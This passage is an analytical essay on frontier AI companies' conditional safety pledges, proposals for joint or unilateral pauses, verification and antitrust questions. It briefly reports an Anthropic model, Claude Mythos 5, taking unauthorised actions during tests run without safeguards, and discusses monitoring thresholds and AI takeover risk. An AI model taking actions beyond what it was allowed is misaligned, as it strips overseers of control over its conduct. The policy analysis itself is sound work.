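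Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may lower them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It called some measures recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar.

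Uncertainty about competitors has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only after confirming that a competitor is careless, so it must keep them if it doesn't know. Anthropic must delay only if it has confirmed that its competitors are careful or far behind, which means it can continue when it doesn't know. On this point Anthropic has made the weaker promise, despite its stronger reputation for caution. However, its promise covers development, while much of OpenAI's framework concerns what must be in place before a release.

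OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer is also well designed. Two companies can't both be the safer one, so if both kept to this condition, they could not use each other as an excuse to keep lowering their standards. Google DeepMind's clause has no such requirement, and neither does the part of Anthropic's policy that applies when a careless competitor is close.

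### Is the careful developer safer?

The argument so far assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. The relevant comparison is with the company that would take its place, probably OpenAI or Google, not with the most reckless company in the industry.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has outside experts grade the main developers on safety. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Anthropic had the highest underlying score, which somewhat supports its claim to be more careful, but the gap between it and its likely replacements was small. The grades can't be turned into an estimate of relative risk, because they mostly reflect what companies publish and promise, and they predate both Anthropic's rewrite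 of its policy and the accidents of 2026.

The accidents don't clearly separate the companies either. OpenAI had the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July 2026, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies temporarily paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately run its models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test. The incidents are therefore less alarming as a guide to how the released models behave, but they still raise some concern about how carefully the company ran its tests.

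Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare developers, because a company that tests its models harder and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. A company's response to an accident may be more informative. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old teams. But it also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz notes that it later walked this letter back. A company that justifies its place at the frontier by its candour about risk has to do better than that first explanation.

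Anthropic's openness to inspection is better evidence in its favour. The company gave METR extensive access to non-public data, including a private version of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR also thought the public version understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. A less careful company might not have given outsiders the access they needed to make that criticism. However, Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's findings, and the review covered only Anthropic, so it offers no comparison with OpenAI or Google.

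Amodei prefers to point to decisions that cost his company something. His examples in his answer to Calvin included Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biological information, its delay in releasing Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the American military over how the government may use its models. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost the company substantially, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The filtering and the delay bear directly on catastrophic risk. The other two are better evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle than that its most advanced systems are under control.

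Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei regards these as ordinary for a company in his business. He may well be right, but if they are ordinary, they can't be what makes Anthropic a better company to have at the frontier.

Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement that it "is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute whose graders had put Anthropic first. The two judgements are consistent because the grades compare companies with each other, while the statement is about whether Anthropic is safe at all. In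 Mowshowitz's phrase, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Amodei's argument requires only that Anthropic compare favourably with other developers, so the statement would not refute it even if true.

### The charge of a broken promise

The signatories also accuse Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges. Calvin cites version 3.0 as an example, because the company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk.

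Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of version 3.0, defended the change when it came out. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and he held the company responsible for that impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had been distorting its safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

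In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a pause by only some developers. These views are consistent, because a pause by everyone removes the danger for as long as it lasts, while a pause by only the most careful developer may just leave the work to less careful ones.

His defence answers the accusation that Anthropic had promised never to change its mind, but is less successful against the accusation that the pledge turned out to be worth little. The footnote in version 2.2 applied when another developer was passing a dangerous threshold, or about to, without proper safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen in February 2026. So the company used its general power to rewrite the policy, rather than the exception it had written in advance, and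 it still has that power over Appendix A. Changes need the approval of the board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a real check, but both belong to Anthropic.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the earlier approach, Anthropic would have had to put adequate safeguards in place for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress before it could continue. Under version 3.4, the company must carry out its own safety plans and publish reports on them, but it need not stop if it cannot achieve the stronger measures it recommends to the industry.

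Critics also complain that Anthropic has never said what would make it halt. Anthropic replies that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests would show that a threshold has been crossed, or which safeguards would be enough. It prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe and then judge that argument. It can also point to progress on its nonbinding goals. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

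Anthropic has delayed some of its work in 2026 though no rule required it to, so a developer free to choose doesn't always choose to go faster. But competition seems to limit how much caution a developer chooses. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says may get longer over time.

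## The case for stopping if rivals stop too

People who want a joint halt or slowdown would like to close the gap between the wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry and the much shorter one Anthropic has adopted alone. They grant that a developer that stops alone may only hand its lead to someone else, but they don't think it has to stop alone. If all the rivals stopped together, and each could see that the others had stopped, no developer would lose its place in the race by being careful.

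A developer that commits to stopping if its rivals stop too has, by design, made a decision that evidence about rivals could change. Whether evidence about danger could also change it depends on the terms of the commitment. Proposals made since 2023 differ considerably in what they call for, whom they address, and what would happen if somebody refused.

### From an open letter to a verified pause

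In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to every AI laboratory. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked the laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory paused, and no government required one to.

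Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He has a point about alignment research, but people could also have used a pause to work out how to check whether a company or a country had stopped. They could have done that however weak the models were, and more than three years later there was still no agreed method.

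The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no end date and applies only to superintelligence. It also reverses the burden of proof, because the ban would stay in force if there were no evidence either way. But it does not say who should enforce the ban or what should happen to a country that ignored it.

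In June 2026 Favaro and Clark made a more modest request on Anthropic's behalf, that the world should have the option of a verified pause. Anthropic would take part only if the other frontier developers did too.

A month later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so companies had no such request to refuse.

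Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they thought the evidence did not yet justify a slowdown. One example, from The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

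The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the letter is good evidence that many people in the race would like a way to slow down together. It is weaker evidence that their companies would accept any particular limit, because signing carried no commitment.

### Amodei's steps and the law he wants

In September Amodei proposed three steps, each of which would bind more parties than the last. The first, which Anthropic committed to immediately, is to have embedded evaluators check whether the company follows the safety practices it describes. These evaluators are outside experts, from groups such as METR, with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.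 The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. A full pause is therefore the last and hardest stage of Amodei's plan, although he wrote in November that pausing is infeasible and undesirable.

His November essay is mostly about legislation. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refused to take part could endanger the public. The law he proposes would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

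- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to observe the 60-to-90-day wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
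- Regulators would block models that crossed set capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

An American company that refused would break the law. If China refused, Amodei would rely on export controls and America's existing lead. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much the waiting period would slow AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates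 are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The rest of the time would have to come from the capability thresholds, and he has not proposed any values for them.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold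 would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number means better prediction. Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier, without saying what the first limit should be. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. That is a serious gap in a limit meant to hold rivals to the same standard, because a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable in other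 ways.

OpenAI bases its case for common limits on its own experience. It makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and it says that holding back its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). With shared standards, the more careful companies would not fall behind for being careful. But Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused to comply, and they gave governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes.

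They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they asked every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. Taken literally, that commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do, but the thresholds that would put it into practice depend on an agreement among the companies.

### Pausing before the negotiation

In most of these proposals, a developer or country stops once its rivals have agreed to stop. Lifland and his colleagues think the United States should stop first. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without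 losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

A pause would test how China responds to real American restraint, but the United States would lose part of its lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a pause would also slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could steal or use to train their own would be less advanced.

The plan has a timing problem, though. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Arms negotiations have often taken years. Unless China slowed down during the talks, the United States would have to declare them a failure within months, perhaps before either side had made a serious offer.

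The AI Futures Project describes four ways the American government could pace its own companies. It would begin with a pause, then move to one of two other rules, and adopt a risk limit last, if at all.

| Option | The rule | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies spend all their computing power on serving existing models to customers | Check that no computing power goes to training |
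| Shares of computing power | At least 70%, say, goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research | Auditors inside the company check the shares, and the company publishes the safety research so that it gains little by disguising other work as safety |
| Older models only | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to automate AI research | Auditors look at what newer models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research |
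| Risk limit | Each company keeps its estimated risk of existential catastrophe below a ceiling, such as 1% a month | Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the risk, and regulators average the results |

The risk limit shows how much a rival can affect what counts as acceptable. The group supposes, for illustration, that racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. For three companies, the limit would then be roughly 1% a month each, which would add up to a 40% risk in about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group calls its figure "enormously high" and would lower it if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China sped up. Evidence about danger still matters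 under such a limit, since a company that looked too risky would have to hold back, but the limit itself changes with the race. The group has since argued against relying on safety cases to pace development for now.

### A treaty and the states outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan for a joint halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban very large training runs, defined by the number of calculations they use. Members would move their AI chips into registered sites where inspectors could monitor them. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

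Members would refuse to sell AI chips to a country that stayed out of the agreement, and could impose sanctions on it. If it still went ahead with dangerous development, they could sabotage the work or, as a last resort, use force. The justification is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

This answers the race argument more fully than a voluntary pause can, because it does not depend on every rival cooperating. But it would work much better against a small state than a large one. If China or the United States refused, the coalition that the draft requires would not exist, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear power might start the catastrophe the members hoped to avoid. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

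### What precaution recommends

Most of these proposals rest on some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a serious harm without waiting for proof of it. Governments adopted a mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is much stronger, since it would forbid a technology until there is a consensus that it is safe.

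The race argument is also precautionary. No one has shown that a Chinese lead in AI would be ruinous or permanent, but Bessent and Amodei think the risk is serious enough to keep building now. Advocates of a pause reason in much the same way about AI built by any country, so it is hard for Bessent and Amodei to dismiss a pause merely because the catastrophe it guards against is uncertain.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning a new drug may protect patients from its side effects, but it may also leave them to die of the disease. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear guidance only because they ignore some of the risks. For AI, the strong form would forbid the United States to continue, because its system might cause a catastrophe, and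 also forbid it to halt alone, because China's might. It would forbid a joint halt as well if the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented also count as a catastrophe.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends a narrower version, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows from John Rawls three conditions for using this rule: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and the options they reject have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people don't base the decision on a far-fetched disaster.

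The worst realistic outcome is that an American AI kills everyone if the United States continues, or that a Chinese one does if the United States halts alone. Gardiner's rule takes no account of which is more likely, so it gives no reason to prefer either course. A joint halt that both sides can verify would at worst mean years without the medicine and growth that AI might have brought. The rule therefore favours a joint halt, as long as people care little enough about those benefits. Someone convinced by Bostrom's argument will say that people care a great deal, because many of those alive now would die during a long halt. That objection is much weaker against a halt of a year or two, which is shorter than many of the waiting times Bostrom calculates.

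Daniel Steel answers Sunstein with a consistency condition in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A precaution is acceptable only if the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, would not also forbid it. If a credible route to catastrophe is enough evidence, precaution can't justify continuing, because there is a credible route from one's own AI. It also can't justify halting alone if there is an equally credible route from the rival's. A stricter standard might exclude one of these threats, but one has to apply it to both. Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax while treating the loss of America's lead as a disaster. He may have better evidence for the second danger, but Steel's condition would require him to present it.

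Either pacing or a full halt can pass Steel's test if rivals adopt it jointly and it doesn't create its own credible route to catastrophe, such as secret cheating. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the least burdensome, so he would choose pacing if it protected people as well as a full halt would.

Precaution is also limited here because no company or government can choose a joint halt by itself. It can only offer to stop if the others do, and help build ways to check that they have stopped. If the others refuse, it must again choose between continuing and halting alone. Gardiner's rule may give a tie between those two options, and Steel's condition may rule out both.

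### Whether anyone could check

Verification looks feasible inside American companies. Embedded evaluators could see training runs, read internal records, and compare what a company does with what it has promised. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and the evaluators Anthropic has invited in have no such power behind them. This is a good objection to relying on the voluntary step alone, but Amodei's proposed law would partly meet it by letting regulators block a model.

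Checking on another country is much harder. Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering users' questions. When governments banned nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests because they could not detect them from a distance.

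One reply is to count chips instead of trying to measure progress. Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need large buildings and a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues would track the chips and then inspect how their owners use them. With this method, a full halt would probably be easier to verify than a slowdown. Inspectors enforcing a halt need only find out whether any large training run is going on. To enforce a slowdown, they would have to judge how fast the models are improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI. Countries may therefore find it harder to agree on a slowdown than on a halt.

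The checks can be imperfect as long as they find cheating before it produces a lead that nobody could reverse. Suppose a cheating country would need 12 months of secret work to gain such a lead, and inspectors would usually discover the work within three. The other side could then resume development having lost about three months, and the cheater would have gained little. If inspectors needed 15 months, the agreement would be dangerous to sign.

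Delay makes a joint stop harder to verify. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after three years a country could do with one chip what used to take eight, and a secret project would be much easier to hide. Scher and colleagues would ban the research behind such improvements, and they accept that further advances in AI could make their agreement less effective. But such a ban is hard to enforce, because inspectors can find a building full of chips far more easily than a few people with a new idea. Evidence about how well verification works is therefore directly relevant to whether countries should stop jointly, and if they wait for clearer evidence of danger, they may no longer be able to check that others have stopped.

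### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American competition law could make a voluntary slowdown illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a promise by rivals to slow down could count as a restriction of output, which courts treat the same way as price-fixing. A court that took this view would probably not accept safety as a defence. Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver.

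Many people who know the law think AI laboratories don't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any laboratory that has a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

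These assurances apply more clearly to discussing safety than to agreeing to slow down. Woodward had in mind a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq, the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts doubted that the agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers lost after arguing that it had banned competitive bidding to protect the public.

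The companies could quickly find out how real the obstacle is by asking the Justice Department to review a specific agreement before they signed it. Congress could also avoid the problem by passing a law that limits every frontier company, since such a law isn't an agreement between competitors. Each company can also take precautions independently despite the uncertainty. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says that the companies don't need to wait for a law or an exemption to begin, and that OpenAI would most clearly need the government for international coordination.

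### Who gains from a slower race

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thinks everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, argues that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators aren't independent enough. One evaluator, METR, has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

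These are good reasons not to let Anthropic choose its own evaluators or draft its own law, but they aren't evidence that a slowdown is unnecessary, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Amodei's proposals would also deny Anthropic some of the protection an incumbent might want. They exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws, and keep AI companies liable for harm even when they comply with the regulations, as Mowshowitz notes with approval.

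Whether incumbents would gain depends a good deal on the kind of rule. Audits and paperwork take a larger share of a small company's income than a big one's, so they favour richer companies. A ceiling on capability holds back the companies closest to it. If a full pause set that ceiling only at the frontier, smaller companies could keep improving their weaker models and would catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but could not overtake them. The leaders would keep their existing customers for a time but lose much of the technical advantage that attracted those customers.

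## The case for stopping whatever rivals do

Every plan for a joint halt leaves open what a company should do if no others join. Some people think it should stop anyway, for three separate reasons. The first is that nobody can yet control AI far more capable than people, so it makes no difference who builds it and a company gains nothing by being first. The second is that no company may impose a risk of death on billions of people who haven't agreed to it, even if a rival is about to do the same. The third is that a halt that cost a company a fortune would convince people who have ignored its warnings, and might lead them to act.

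### Who wants a company to stop alone

Fewer people want to stop whatever rivals do than opponents of the idea tend to suppose. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" He cites the campaign group PauseAI, which mainly asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. But he is answering people who fear that the United States would halt while China raced ahead. Advocates of stopping alone usually ask for a much smaller step, a halt by one American company.

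Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but their main demand is a halt by all the major powers, not by one company alone. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country "would destroy the world in its stead". They add that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. They don't defend OpenAI for carrying on, but they want governments to take the decision away from the companies because they don't expect a lone closure to save anybody.

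The hunger strikers of September 2025 also differed on whether to ask a company to stop alone. Guido Reichstadter, a member of the campaign group Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing AI immediately and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, the SF Standard (2025) reports. His demand that it stop did not depend on those negotiations. Michaël Trazzi, fasting in London in support of him, asked the head of Google DeepMind to promise not to release new frontier models if rival companies made similar promises, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

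A researcher who resigns stops alone, on a small scale. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September 2026. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has a stake in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Many who left earlier objected to how their company was run. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* That objection is a good reason to move to a more careful company, but Coxon had already done so. To Vima reports that he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but left because he believes no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

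Coxon refuses to take part himself, but he hasn't asked Anthropic to halt alone. He called for more coordination and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without quitting. Forlini (2026) complained that he had failed to explain what anyone should do about the danger. That seems a little harsh, though his proposals were thin. Samin, a critic of Anthropic who writes on LessWrong, thinks nobody should work there on making models more capable, but he has no strong view against working there on alignment.

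### If nobody can control it

Some of the best support for the argument from control comes from people who still work at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align advanced systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his remarks and Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. If there is still no reliable method when somebody builds superintelligence, the relative risk will be close to 1, because careful and careless developers alike will lose control. The fear that China would use superintelligence for bad ends is also weaker in that case, since the Chinese government would have to control the system to misuse it.

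If the technology leads to catastrophe whoever builds it, one company's halt does no harm but may do no good either. The most obvious way it could help is by delaying the catastrophe. A delay of only three months would give eight billion people a combined two billion more years of life, and somebody might find a solution in that time.

The argument from control is weakest where it moves from "no reliable method" to "no difference between developers". Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is far from certainty, and he thinks the risk from current models is low, according to CTV News. Care could therefore matter a lot. A careful company might run a 5% risk where a careless one runs 20%. A relative risk near 1 requires something closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares that present methods are bound to fail. Evidence can bear on that view. The argument from control would fail if researchers found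 an alignment method that kept working as models grew more capable, and it would become very hard to reject if one method after another failed.

### Risking other people's lives

Critics of Anthropic on LessWrong have argued that building a possible doomsday machine is wrong in the way murder is. They say that if several people are planning to kill a man, you still may not kill him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work. One defender of strategies like Anthropic's replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. A critic answered that the surgeon needs the patient's permission. The same answer applies to Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery. His patient can weigh the odds and refuse, but nobody has asked most of the people whose lives an AI company would be risking.

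The critic would follow a rule here rather than work out which choice leads to fewer deaths, because people are bad at predicting the consequences of breaking such rules. They are probably worse at it when they stand to become rich. Someone who treats the arrival of dangerous AI as inevitable also stops feeling responsible for helping to cause it.

The defender pointed out that keeping nuclear weapons risks mass death, so the rule seems to require a country to disarm even if its enemies don't. The critic accepted that this might be right, but many people would rather give up the rule than accept that conclusion.

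Any such rule also needs a level of risk below which it doesn't apply. Drivers and airlines impose tiny risks on bystanders without asking them, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. A 10% chance of killing everyone is far above that level, but the objection would no longer apply if the danger from AI fell to that of ordinary flying. Evidence about the danger can therefore change the conclusion of someone who argues from consent.

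Evidence about rivals cannot change the conclusion of someone who relies on consent alone. Suppose a company learned for certain that its halt would hand the lead to a reckless competitor and raise the risk to everyone from 20% to 30%. That person would still tell it to halt. Bessent's argument for continuing has the opposite flaw, because it concerns only China. People who criticise the race argument for ignoring evidence should admit that the consent argument ignores some too. They can reply that a refusal to kill isn't worth much if it lapses whenever someone else is willing to kill, an idea philosophers discuss under the name of integrity. That may be a good reason to disregard what rivals do, but halting in this example would add ten percentage points to the risk for billions of people who did not consent to that either.

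The critic did allow that a company that kept building might be only "morally murky", not evil, if it loudly told the public that it might be making a doomsday machine and campaigned for governments to shut down its whole industry. Amodei has done part of this by warning of catastrophe and asking for a law that could block his own models, but he has not asked anyone to shut the industry down. Coxon also objects to who makes the decision. In the translation of his statement in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he says nobody should launch a gamble of this size from a private company's Slack, the chat program its staff use.

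### A halt as a signal

The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that one company, no matter which, close and announce that it doesn't want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone. Warnings alone require little sacrifice, and AI companies have issued them while preparing to sell shares, so outsiders can dismiss them as advertising. Coxon felt he had to write that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September, and it would be hard to accuse the company of advertising if it gave that money up. Rivals that say they would slow down if the others did would also have to deal with a competitor that had actually stopped.

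The essay's author expects that a shutdown would probably not bring about sensible regulation, but thinks the present strategy is even less likely to work. It doesn't have to be likely to be worth trying. Suppose that the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If a careful company halts and nobody responds, the risk rises to 22%, because the field has lost its most careful member. If the halt leads to a general slowdown, the risk falls to 10%. Call the chance of that response p. The halt then reduces the overall risk if

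10p + 22(1 − p) < 20,

which is true when p is more than one in six. These are invented figures, but they show how the arguments from control and signalling support each other. If nobody can control the technology, the loss of a careful developer adds nothing to the risk, the 22 becomes 20, and any chance of a response is enough. This is probably the strongest case for halting alone. It needs no absolute rule, and it doesn't assume that rivals will follow.

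Coxon's resignation is a small test of whether acts of sacrifice persuade people. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to the danger surged, partly because chief executives called for a slowdown. Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke out, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. When Anthropic committed on its own to let in outside evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

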